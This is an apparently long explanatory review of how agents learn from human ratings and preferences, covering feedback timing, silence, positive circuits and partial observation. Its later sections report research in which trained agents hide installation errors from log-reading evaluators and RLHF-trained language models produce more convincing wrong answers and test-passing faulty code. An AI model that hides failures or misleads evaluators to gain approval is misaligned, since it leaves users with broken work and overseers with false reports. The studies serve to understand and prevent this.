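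The most common cause of failure was the object moving out of range of the cameras that tracked it. The software then kept using the object's last known position. Knox rated Nexi's behaviour according to where he could see the object was, but the algorithm applied his ratings to the old position. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and Knox then taught Nexi four new behaviours in four consecutive sessions. Each took between 4.7 and 9.5 minutes of active training, compared with 27.3 minutes for the one behaviour he had taught successfully before. The alarm can't explain all of this improvement, because by then Knox also had a better training strategy and another half day of practice. Knox was one of TAMER's inventors, so a newcomer would probably have found the mismatches even harder to diagnose.

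### How a short delay window blames the waiting

Nexi's software treats staying still as an action. During a long pause, it records one "stay" step after another, and each can receive credit or blame. It divides the credit for each feedback press evenly over the window from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds before the press.

Suppose the kitchen robot works the same way. It turns the dial to 250°C in 1.5 seconds and then stands still, and the software records the pause as a series of 1.5-second "stay" steps. The evaluator walks over to read the dial and presses "bad" 3 seconds after the robot stops turning it. The table shows which steps receive the "bad" feedback with this window and with a much longer one.

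| Recorded step | Time before the press | Blame with a window of 0.2 to 0.8 s | Blame with a window of 0.2 to 4.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the dial | 3.0 to 4.5 s | 0% | 30% |
| First "stay" | 1.5 to 3.0 s | 0% | 37.5% |
| Second "stay" | 0 to 1.5 s | 100% | 32.5% |

With the short window, the robot learns nothing about the dial and learns that waiting is bad, which can make its behaviour worse. Suppose that, once the dial is at 250°C, its model predicts a rating of 0.2 for standing still and 0.1 for turning the dial further. If each update corrects a tenth of the error, the press lowers the prediction for standing still to 0.08. Next time, the robot will turn the dial further, even though the evaluator was objecting to too much heat.

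The longer window covers the dial step but still assigns 70% of the blame to the waiting. It would also spread her quick reactions over several unrelated steps.

Another option is to stop recording "stay" steps and count the pause as part of the action before it. The software then assigns all the blame to the dial setting, which is correct in this case. But if the dial setting was correct and she pressed "bad" because the robot was wasting time, this rule penalizes a good setting. The press comes at the same moment in both cases, so timing alone can't distinguish them. The software needs another signal, such as a separate "carry on" button similar to the guidance button that Thomaz and colleagues planned. A display showing whether the robot is planning or has finished could also prevent some ambiguous presses.

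### What an evaluator's silence can mean

Evaluators also pause, and learning algorithms need a way to interpret their silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) argue in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that the meaning of silence depends on a person's training strategy. Some people reward right actions and do nothing about wrong ones, so their silence suggests disapproval. Others only punish wrong actions, so their silence suggests approval. People with a balanced strategy usually respond to both, so their silence gives little information about whether an action was right.

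The researchers recorded how people trained a virtual dog to chase away rats. Of 227 sessions with volunteers, some of them from online groups for dog trainers, 125 followed the reward-focused strategy, 93 the balanced one and 6 the punishment-focused one. In the other 3, people rarely responded. On Mechanical Turk, where the agent appeared as a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow, about 86% of sessions followed the balanced strategy. An algorithm that assumes silence always means the same thing will therefore misinterpret some people in either group.

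Loftin and colleagues turn this into a probability model. Let μ₊ be the probability that someone stays silent after an action she considers right, μ₋ the same for an action she considers wrong, and ε the probability that she misjudges the action. Then

P(silence, if the action was right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence, if the action was wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

For a reward-focused person, μ₊ might be 0.1 and μ₋ 0.9. With these values and the volunteers' average error rate of about 0.085, silence has a probability of 0.17 after a right action and 0.83 after a wrong one. If the algorithm started with even odds, silence should make it 83% sure that the action was wrong. For a punishment-focused person, with the values of μ₊ and μ₋ swapped, silence should make it 83% sure that the action was right.

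The simpler of the two versions tested assumed a balanced strategy and therefore ignored silence. It learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, while algorithms that treated feedback as a numerical reward did so in 17% when they ignored silence and 19% when they scored it as zero. Its advantage comes from treating each signal as evidence about which action is right, not from interpreting silence.

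The other version inferred each person's strategy during training. It needed significantly fewer steps than the simpler version to learn the task completely, but about the same number to get half or three quarters of it right. This is probably because it first needed enough explicit feedback to identify the strategy. About three quarters of the sessions in this comparison began with a reward-focused strategy, for which interpreting silence should help most.

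In these experiments the dog made a new choice every two seconds, so each silence followed a definite action. The same reasoning could badly mislead a robot that records each step of a pause as a "stay" action. If a reward-focused evaluator says nothing while the robot waits, each silent step multiplies the robot's estimated odds that waiting is wrong by about five. After three steps, or 4.5 seconds, those odds are more than 100 to 1, though the evaluator may just have been waiting for the robot to do something.

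Instructions to teachers can reduce the ambiguity of silence. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) had 26 people train an agent in a version of Pac-Man. It found that the usefulness of their feedback depended on both the instructions they received and how the algorithm interpreted silence. According to Peng and colleagues, these teachers were silent 30% of the time on average, so how silence is interpreted affects a large part of the data.

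When someone doesn't correct an agent, it can mean that they have missed a mistake or are still waiting. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes, and to push the arm towards the right hole when necessary. People failed to correct 11.3% of the robot's failures when it was on course to succeed in only a quarter of its attempts, but 2.8% when it was on course to succeed in three quarters. The researchers had expected people to miss more of the better robot's failures because they would trust it too much. They suggest that people instead gave the worse robot the benefit of the doubt and waited until it was clearly about to fail. An algorithm that treats a lack of correction as approval would therefore misjudge a larger share of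 failures by the robot that most needs correcting.

### Do people penalise hesitation more than error?

If people punish an agent more for hesitating than for making mistakes, training could favour agents that act quickly and wrongly. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. The researchers showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before and after the first video, each person bet $2 on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss, and said how confident they were. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

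| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle and pushed it instead | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos flask in the bin | +0.19 |

People lost more confidence in the robot when it froze than when it smoothly carried out the wrong plan, but the evidence for any difference between the five failures is weak. It missed the researchers' significance threshold after they corrected for multiple tests (q = 0.068, threshold 0.05). The average scores for freezing and the marker pen failure differ by 0.78 points, less than the standard error of either average. The thermos result is also weak evidence that people forgave the failure, because 42% of those who saw that video thought the robot had succeeded.

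The bets also measure what people expect the robot to do next, which can differ from how they would rate what it just did. Someone who would have pressed "bad" when a robot dropped a stapler in the bin could still reasonably bet on it to manage the bottle next time, because it has shown that it can grip, carry and release an object. The robot that froze never moved the bottle, so people may have marked it down for failing at the task rather than for hesitating.

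Other videos in the experiment come closer to testing hesitation alone. In one, the robot froze for the same 15 seconds and then put the bottle in the bin. The average score rose by 1.60 points, compared with 1.31 after a video in which the robot succeeded without trouble. The differences between the videos that ended in success were not significant. This suggests that people don't hold a pause against a robot once they have seen it finish the job. An evaluator who rates the robot during the pause doesn't yet know whether it will finish.

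## What mistakes do people make when an action's result comes later?

An evaluator has too little to judge when an agent pauses, but when it keeps moving, what she sees can mislead her about what will follow. In the Mountain Car task, for example, a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The goal is at the top of the right slope, but the car first has to accelerate left and climb part of the opposite slope. The best rule is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving.

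An evaluator who judges by the distance to the goal will press "bad" when the car accelerates to the left and "good" when it accelerates to the right. A car that learns from these ratings will always accelerate to the right, so it will climb part of the slope, roll back, and never leave the valley. Although the evaluator has seen every movement and the algorithm may have matched every press to the correct action, her ratings are wrong because she rewards visible progress in a task where the car has to move away from the goal to reach it.

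### Rating the car's moves or recommending them

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of teaching the car. Ten students could approve or disapprove of its last action, and another ten could recommend left or right for its next one. Each student had half a second per step to respond but could adjust this interval. The researchers checked each response against the best rule.

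The recommendations were almost twice as accurate as the ratings. Both groups had heard the same explanation of the task and its solution, so the raters' low accuracy probably isn't due to not knowing that the car has to drive left. Bignold and colleagues suspect that the response delay is the cause. A recommendation that arrives one step late is usually still correct because the car is still rolling in the same direction, but a late rating is about an action that the car may no longer be taking.

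If each rating counts towards the next action, ratings could be only 45% accurate even when the evaluator judges every action correctly. This rough estimate assumes that an untrained car picks at random from its three actions (left, right and no acceleration), only one of which is correct. A "good" rating then falls on a correct action a third of the time, and a "bad" rating falls on a wrong action two thirds of the time. The estimate also assumes that 66.22% of ratings are positive, as they were in the experiment.

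The researchers also suggest that rating actions is harder than recommending them, because a rater has to assess whatever the car has just done, while someone who recommends actions can follow a simple rule.

Bignold and colleagues found that the accuracy of people's ratings varied widely across the hill without any obvious pattern. If people had rewarded visible progress, their ratings should have been least accurate when the car needed to drive left, away from the goal. Recommendations were least accurate in the middle of the hill, where the researchers think people reacted too late to a change in the best action. But there were too few ratings to measure their accuracy reliably across the hill. The 20 participants responded in only 9.15 steps each on average, and those who recommended actions did so more than twice as often as those who rated them, which leaves about 60 ratings at most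 for up to 400 combinations of position and speed. The researchers had also told everyone the solution, so the experiment can't show how often an uninformed evaluator would punish the car for driving away from the goal.

### Can evaluators solve the problem by thinking ahead?

TAMER relies on evaluators to think ahead before giving feedback. In Mountain Car, someone who knows the solution can plausibly do this. She only has to recognise that a push to the left is better than the alternatives, without calculating how many steps it will save.

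She also has to know what the agent will do afterwards. Driving left helps only if the car then accelerates back to the right. Similarly, 250°C is a reasonable setting for the lasagne if the robot plans to brown the top for five minutes and then turn the oven down, but a bad one if the robot is about to leave for 45 minutes.

These requirements undermine one of the main attractions of ratings, which is that the evaluator needn't be an expert at the task. When an action's result comes many steps later, she can't yet use it to judge the action, so she needs to know much of the solution.

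The psychological study *Credit Assignment* suggests that people can learn from how things turn out, but only roughly. Participants moved through an 11-by-11 grid to find the most valuable of four targets. Each step carried a small penalty, and people had up to 40 attempts at the same grid. The researchers compared participants' performance with several models of learning, and the best match was a model that gives every step in an attempt equal credit for the target reached. Under this rule, the steps in a pointless detour get as much credit as the steps that led to the target.

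Models that pass value back from one step to the previous one did worse than people at first but eventually overtook them. People did better early on because they could see the layout and plan a route, which supports Knox and Stone's view that people think ahead. But they then explored less than the models and settled for worse routes. These participants were choosing their own moves, and a model can match their scores without describing how they reasoned. Still, the result suggests that evaluators foresee consequences most reliably when they already know the task or can see the way to the goal.

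### Why adding up praise can keep an agent from finishing

Alternatively, the algorithm can add up future ratings. It could then learn that driving left leads to praise later, even if the evaluator praises the car only for reaching the top. However, people don't only praise final results, and they give far more praise than criticism.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone describe the "positive circuits problem". A circuit is a series of actions that brings the agent back to where it started, such as a walk around the room. If the ratings along a circuit add up to more than zero, the agent can repeat it and collect praise indefinitely, whereas reaching the goal ends the run and stops the praise.

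Suppose a robot has to walk to a goal 19 steps away, and its ratings average +0.5 per step whether it walks towards the goal or in circles. With a discount factor γ, circling forever is worth

0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99, circling is worth 50, while the 19 steps to the goal are worth 8.7. To make finishing worth more than circling, the evaluator has to add a bonus larger than 0.5γ / (1 − γ) for the last step. This minimum doesn't depend on the length of the route.

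| Discount factor γ | Value of circling forever | Bonus needed at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7 | more than 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 5 | more than 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | more than 49.5 |
| 1 | infinite | no bonus is large enough |

If each press of the button counts as 1 and γ is 0.99, the evaluator would have to press "good" about 50 extra times at the goal, which few people would think of doing.

Knox and Stone had good reason to expect mostly positive ratings. They looked at 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or drive the mountain car, and found that 45 had given more praise than criticism and one had given equal amounts. The 45 included eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear even ten lines per game.

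To test the effect of this praise, Knox and Stone used models of 19 people's ratings from the earlier Mountain Car experiment to train new agents with different discount factors (γ). At γ = 1, all 19 models produced agents with the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. Yet with every model, the agent at γ = 1 collected more predicted praise per run than the one at γ = 0. The researchers watched five of the agents at γ = 1, and all five went around in circuits.

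The people whose ratings these models were based on had trained agents that tried to maximize only the next rating, and they might have rated a different kind of learner differently. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people each trained an agent to navigate a small maze, using one of five discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose. It was significantly higher at γ = 0 than at γ = 0.9 or γ = 1, although each group had only 7 to 10 people.

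Some people did adapt. At γ = 0, everyone gave more praise than criticism, but at 0.99 and above, most people gave more criticism than praise. One person at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to rewards and that only punishment worked. But 35 of the 42 models that the agents learned from these ratings still contained at least one circuit with a positive total, including half of those learned from people who had mostly criticised.

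### What a short horizon costs

The simplest remedy is to set the discount factor γ to 0 or close to it. A rating ten steps ahead counts for about 3% of its value at γ = 0.7, compared with 90% at γ = 0.99, so a low γ makes endless praise worth little. Researchers who trained agents from human ratings had already tended to choose lower values than usual (0 in the extreme case, TAMER), apparently without noticing the pattern.

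At γ = 0, the evaluator has to supply all the foresight herself. Knox and Stone (2014) describe this as micromanagement in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. She can't just reward the robot for reaching the goal, because that reward affects only the last step. She has to show it which action is right at every step. The robot learns the steps without learning what they are for, so if someone blocks its usual path, it has no reason to look for another.

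The same article tests an alternative that keeps the long horizon. When the agent reaches the goal, the software moves it back to the start, and the agent treats the move as an ordinary step in one endless task. Reaching the goal then no longer ends the praise. If walking to the goal and walking in circles both earn 0.5 per step, even one extra press at the goal makes repeated trips there earn more than circling.

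In the maze, this change mostly removed the disadvantage of long horizons. Agents generally performed well at every discount factor below 1, and the researchers report the first successful case of an agent learning from human ratings with a long horizon and ordinary step lengths. They also found evidence that such agents learned where the goal was and not just how to get there, which would help if the usual path were blocked.

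However, the maze had only 30 squares, so the agent could recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, algorithms usually update the values of places near the agent more often than those of distant ones. When Knox and Stone limited the agent in this way, its performance fell, apparently because people's mostly positive ratings again caused problems. Their remedy is promising for small tasks but doesn't solve the problem for a household robot.

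### What it means to prefer one clip to another

Many systems show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better, instead of asking for numerical ratings. But people could be judging either what happened in each clip or what it will lead to. The usual method assumes they compare partial return, the total reward the agent collects within each clip. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare regret, which is how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available.

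For tasks without discounting in which each action has a predictable effect, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the largest total reward the agent can still collect from a given situation. A clip's score is its partial return in one model and minus its regret in the other. Both models turn scores into probabilities as Zhu and colleagues did for stretches of driving, so a person prefers a clip that scores d points higher with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

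In the version of Mountain Car that Bignold and colleagues used, the task's own reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the goal. Suppose the car is rolling left and could finish in 60 more steps if it made no mistakes. In clip A, it correctly accelerates left for two steps. In clip B, it accelerates right, which slows it down and lengthens the rest of the journey.

| | Clip A: accelerates left | Clip B: accelerates right |
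|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Steps still needed at the end | 58 | 62 |
| Regret | −60 − (−2 − 58) = 0 | −60 − (−2 − 62) = 4 |
| Chance of being preferred, partial return | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of being preferred, regret | 98% | 2% |

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) illustrates the disagreement with a similar pair of clips, in which both collect −2 and the worse one has a regret of 4. The problem is especially severe in Mountain Car, where the true reward is −1 per step, so any two clips of equal length that end before the goal have the same partial return. An algorithm that uses the partial return model can learn this reward only if it treats the evaluator's preference between such clips as noise. It will more likely learn a different reward that explains her preference.

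In tests with human preferences, Knox and colleagues found that regret described people's choices better than partial return, and that changes in V over a clip carry information about preferences that partial return misses. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that the better fit also led to reward functions closer to what people wanted, but notes that partial return is still attractive because it is simpler to use and more research builds on it.

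These results suggest that people take the future into account when they compare clips. But the regret model assumes that they know what the best decisions are. An evaluator who thinks the car should always head towards the goal will prefer clip B, and under the model this counts as evidence that clip B has the lower regret. The learner may then assign value to moving right in itself. People can also depart from the regret model in hindsight, because outcome bias leads them to judge a decision by how it happened to turn out instead of by what was likely to follow.

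Comparisons don't rule out positive circuits either. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference in score between two clips of equal length, so an algorithm can't infer from the evaluator's choices whether an average step is worth +0.5 or −0.5. In a task that ends at the goal, a long-horizon learner would tend to keep going if the average step is worth +0.5 and to finish quickly if it is worth −0.5.

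### Different scores for the same failure

When an action hasn't yet produced its result, the evaluator has to decide what counts as progress. In Mountain Car, she might reward closeness to the goal, speed, or height on either slope. People can disagree about this even when they know the solution. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues found such disagreement with a robot that played the card game Set (*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*).

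In the card game Set, a player looks for three cards that are either all the same or all different on each of four features: number, shape, colour and fill. The researchers used boards of 12 cards with a single correct answer. The robot made a fixed series of wrong choices before finding it, and 36 people scored each choice from 1 to 10.

A wrong choice can be close to right because it includes one or two of the correct cards, or because it follows the rules on some of the four features. Suppose the robot picks two correct cards and a third that breaks the rules on every feature. On the next board, it picks three wrong cards that follow the rules on three features. Someone who counts correct cards will score the first choice higher, while someone who counts features will score the second higher.

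Georgiou and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to cards and features. Nine people's scores depended significantly only on the cards, seven people's only on the features, and the other 20 people's on both. Scores for correct choices were almost always close to full marks, averaging 9.87, but scores for failures averaged 4.20 and varied widely.

When the researchers trained models in simulation on scores generated from each person's estimated weights, some sensible ways of scoring produced significantly better models than others. People's familiarity with machine learning, AI or the game didn't predict whose scores worked best.

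The participants could see the correct answer and learned at once whether the robot had succeeded, so delay did not cause their disagreement. With a delayed result, evaluators would have to make the same choice about partial credit without knowing the answer. An algorithm that averages their scores might treat the disagreement as random error, even though most people scored fairly consistently. On average, the two weights explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores.

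### How errors change what people comment on

People also give feedback differently when something goes visibly wrong. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed people six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad. In two, the robot added an ingredient correctly. In the other four, it failed to grip a cup, poured from an empty one, spilled onions outside the bowl, or added dishwasher pods. Participants marked the part of the video they wanted to comment on. One group of 32 chose between a good-or-bad rating and an instruction such as "move to left", while another 30 wrote comments in their own words.

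Both groups marked shorter stretches of video when the robot made an error, although the evidence was weaker for written comments. The group that chose between ratings and instructions also marked shorter stretches and spent more time on feedback when errors were more serious. The other group wrote longer comments about errors but didn't spend significantly more time on them.

Praise may refer to most of a run, while criticism may refer to a single moment. This is a problem for algorithms that apply every signal to a window of the same length. A short window would miss much of what the evaluator is praising, and a long one would also apply her criticism to actions she didn't object to.

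However, a short stretch may not contain the cause of the error. Huang and colleagues measured how long the marked stretches were but didn't check whether they included the cause. In a 20-second video, the cause is rarely far from the visible mistake. But an evaluator who watches a recording of the lasagne might mark the moment when the top starts to burn, half an hour after the robot turned the dial, and so blame whatever the robot was doing at 18:30.

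When participants could choose how to give feedback, they usually rated the robot when it succeeded and gave instructions when it failed. Software that keeps only the ratings would therefore receive too much praise and lose many of the corrections, which could make positive circuits more likely. The dishwasher pod error was a partial exception, because more people rated it "bad" than any other error. One participant explained that the robot was missing a concept, which is hard to teach through a series of movements.

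Many of the written comments only named the error, such as the robot missing the bowl, without explaining what caused it or how to avoid it. A learner could probably find the cause of a spilled onion in the last few seconds of movement, but to find out why a lasagne burnt, it would have to search the previous 45 minutes.

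## What does an agent learn when its evaluators cannot see the result?

People who watched the salad videos saw the onions land outside the bowl. But if an evaluator's clip of the kitchen robot ends before the lasagne burns, she has to rate what she thinks happened. Her ratings depend on both her preferences and her guesses about the outcome. A robot trained on them can get better ratings by cooking better dinners or by leading her to guess that the dinners turned out better.

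### Rating the believed result

Lang and colleagues, who gave the earlier example of a software assistant that hides error messages, turn this problem into a mathematical model. Let s be everything that happens in a run and o the part the evaluator observes. The true return G(s) is the total reward she would give the run if she knew everything about it. Since she knows only o, she forms a belief B(s′ | o), which is the probability she gives to each run s′ that could have produced what she saw. The return as she estimates it is the average over these possibilities:

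G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′).

When the evaluator compares two runs, she tends to prefer the one with the higher estimated return, G_obs. Standard RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. Because her choices depend only on G_obs, the reward model learns G_obs, up to a constant, given enough comparisons. Training then searches for the policy with the highest average estimated return, J_obs, but she wants the policy with the highest average true return, J.

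An evaluator who cannot see the result would still estimate it correctly on average if she knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. She would know, for example, how often the agent hides its errors. Real evaluators don't have this knowledge, especially while training is still changing the agent.

### How an agent learns to hide errors

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can install CUDA normally or add an instruction that discards any error messages. It earns 1 point for installing the drivers and 10 for installing CUDA. It loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, and one more if it hides the failure.

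If only the drivers appear in the log, the agent either never tried to install CUDA or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose the evaluator considers these equally likely.

| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
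| CUDA not attempted | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

A hidden failure has a return one point lower than a logged one, but the evaluator estimates it as two points higher. If the installation works half the time, an agent that logs its errors has an average return of 3.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly. An agent that hides its errors has an average return of 3.0, but the evaluator estimates it as 4.5, so training selects this agent.

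Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does and she overestimates its return by more on average. Here the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5 points.

A more suspicious evaluator can prevent this. If she assigns probability q to a hidden failure, she values a log that doesn't mention CUDA at 1 − 6q points. Once q exceeds 5/6, or about 83%, that is less than the −4 points for a visible error, and training selects the agent that logs its errors. In simulations, the trained agents switched at exactly this threshold.

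### When suspicion makes the agent show off

Suspicion can also cause problems. In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, the log reports only errors, so it doesn't show a successful NumPy installation. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove that the installation succeeded, but this produces a long log that the evaluator doesn't want to read.

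Suppose a successful NumPy installation adds 5 points, a failed one subtracts 1, a long log after a success subtracts 1, and the installation works half the time. The table shows the average points each policy earns after Python is installed. "Trust" is the evaluator's probability that the installation succeeded when the log doesn't mention NumPy.

| Policy | True average | Estimate at 10% trust | Estimate at 90% trust |
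|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install with default logging | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with detailed logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The best policy is to install NumPy with default logging, but neither evaluator's feedback leads the agent to it. The distrustful evaluator trains the agent to produce long logs, which lower its score by half a point on average. The trusting evaluator trains it to skip the installation, because she already believes the work is done when the log doesn't mention NumPy.

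The agent trained by the distrustful evaluator shows *overjustification*, which means that the evaluator underestimates its return by less than the best policy's, but its true return is lower. Lang and colleagues compare the agent to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Sometimes the agent learns the wrong policy no matter how much the evaluator trusts it. If CUDA installs successfully less than a third of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. But the log then never mentions CUDA, which looks suspicious. Trying the installation and hiding any errors produces the same log if it fails and a visible success if it works, so on average it looks better than stopping at any level of trust. If the evaluator is suspicious enough that hiding errors looks worse than logging them, the agent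 instead attempts the installation and logs the likely failure to show that it isn't hiding one.

### Why one of the two failures has to occur

Lang and colleagues prove that when training picks the wrong policy, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The result applies when the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best.

The reasoning is short. For any policy, let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates its runs and E⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates them. The gap between the estimated and true averages is then

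J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

The policy that training selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so its J_obs − J must be larger. That requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ with a lower J is overjustification. The agent that skips NumPy under the trusting evaluator shows both.

The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, an evaluator whose choices follow her estimated returns in a regular way, and training that finds the policy that looks best to her. Lang and colleagues admit that people don't calculate expected returns, but think real evaluators would probably make the problem at least as bad.

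The model also leaves out agents that influence the evaluator's belief directly, like the robot that announces a perfect dinner.

### Deception without intent

"Deceptive" here describes a policy's effect on the evaluator's estimates compared with another policy, not a motive. Lang and colleagues base the term on a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. In their simulation, the agent that hides errors is a table of values for the few situations it can be in. The table has no entry for the evaluator or her beliefs, so the agent can't plan to mislead her, but its policy still meets the definition of deceptive inflation.

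Much more evidence would be needed to establish intent to deceive. It would have to show that the agent represents what the evaluator believes and chooses an action because it will make that belief false. An agent could also intend to deceive without showing deceptive inflation, for example if it tries to hide an error from an evaluator who has another way of seeing it.

Finding that a trained agent hides its errors isn't enough to show that it has a hidden goal, since ratings based on an incomplete log are enough to produce this behaviour. The behaviour is harmful even without a hidden goal, because the user still has a broken installation and a log that doesn't mention it.

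### Can the algorithm correct for what the evaluator missed?

If the algorithm knew what the evaluator believes when she sees each log, it could try to infer the true returns from her choices. This works in the NumPy example. If the algorithm knows that she thinks the installation has only a 10% chance of having succeeded when the log doesn't mention NumPy, it can infer that her low ratings reflect this doubt and not a dislike of NumPy.

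Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. Suppose the evaluator considers both equally likely when she sees a success. Her choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. Both are actually worth 10, but values of −90 with error messages on and 110 with them off have the same average and would lead to the same choices. An algorithm that settled on the second pair of values would train the agent to switch off error messages, even if the algorithm had unlimited data and perfect knowledge of her beliefs.

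In general, two sets of returns are indistinguishable if their difference averages out to the same number under the evaluator's belief for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues write the remaining ambiguity as

ker B ∩ im Γ,

where ker B contains the changes to returns that average out to zero under all her beliefs, and im Γ contains the returns that can result from giving each situation a fixed reward. If the two have only zero in common, her choices determine the returns up to a constant, which doesn't affect the choice of policy.

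The researchers tested the correction in four versions of the two examples, using a simulated evaluator and giving the algorithm the evaluator's exact beliefs. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the corrected version found it in three of the four. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain in that case.

Using the correction with real people would be much harder, because their beliefs differ and nobody has a probability in mind for every possible state of a computer. Lang and colleagues do prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred returns, but only where there is no ambiguity.

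It may be easier to give evaluators more information, such as a simulated result. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information. They also suggest letting evaluators ask the agent about what they didn't see, though this would help only if the agent's answers were reliable.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

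These examples use simulated evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a related effect on real people, who had access to the relevant material but little time to check it. They compared the same language models before and after RLHF on two tasks:

- **Reading questions:** The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
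- **Programming:** The model wrote a program to solve a problem. The ten evaluators, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

The researchers used 250 questions for each task. They did not tell evaluators which version of the model had produced an output, and they paid them more for correct judgements. For the reading questions, they trained one model with a reward model specific to the task and another with a general reward model trained on votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses.

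| Task and reward used in training | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. When the model had been trained with the task-specific reward, people were less accurate than a coin toss at judging its reading answers. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

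The evaluators didn't become careless either. They spent the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions, and slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). In each of the three comparisons, at least 71% of the evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, although the programming result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The trained models' wrong answers had fewer of the flaws that people look for. Before training, a model might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. The faulty programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the task's full set of tests but failed the evaluator's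 first test. The trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

The programming experiment was close to a direct test of training on partial observation. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests. This automatic reward agreed with people's judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). But the model still learned from a substitute for human evaluators, and its success in convincing real ones was a side effect.

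When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was the incomplete reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended sophistry" because the developers hadn't instructed or deliberately trained the models to mislead anyone. The results don't show whether the models intended to mislead. The researchers also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. This type of method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but here it did little better than guessing. Models deliberately trained to produce flawed outputs may therefore be a poor guide to misleading outputs that develop by accident.

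The models in these experiments were small (7 billion parameters) and are several generations old, so the error rates shouldn't be applied to current models. Evaluators also had a three-minute limit. Hardly anyone can read 5,000 tokens carefully in that time, and the experiments don't show how people would have done with an hour. The experiments also tested only single answers and programs, which give a person much less to check than an agent's work over many steps.

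### Training a monitor along with the agent

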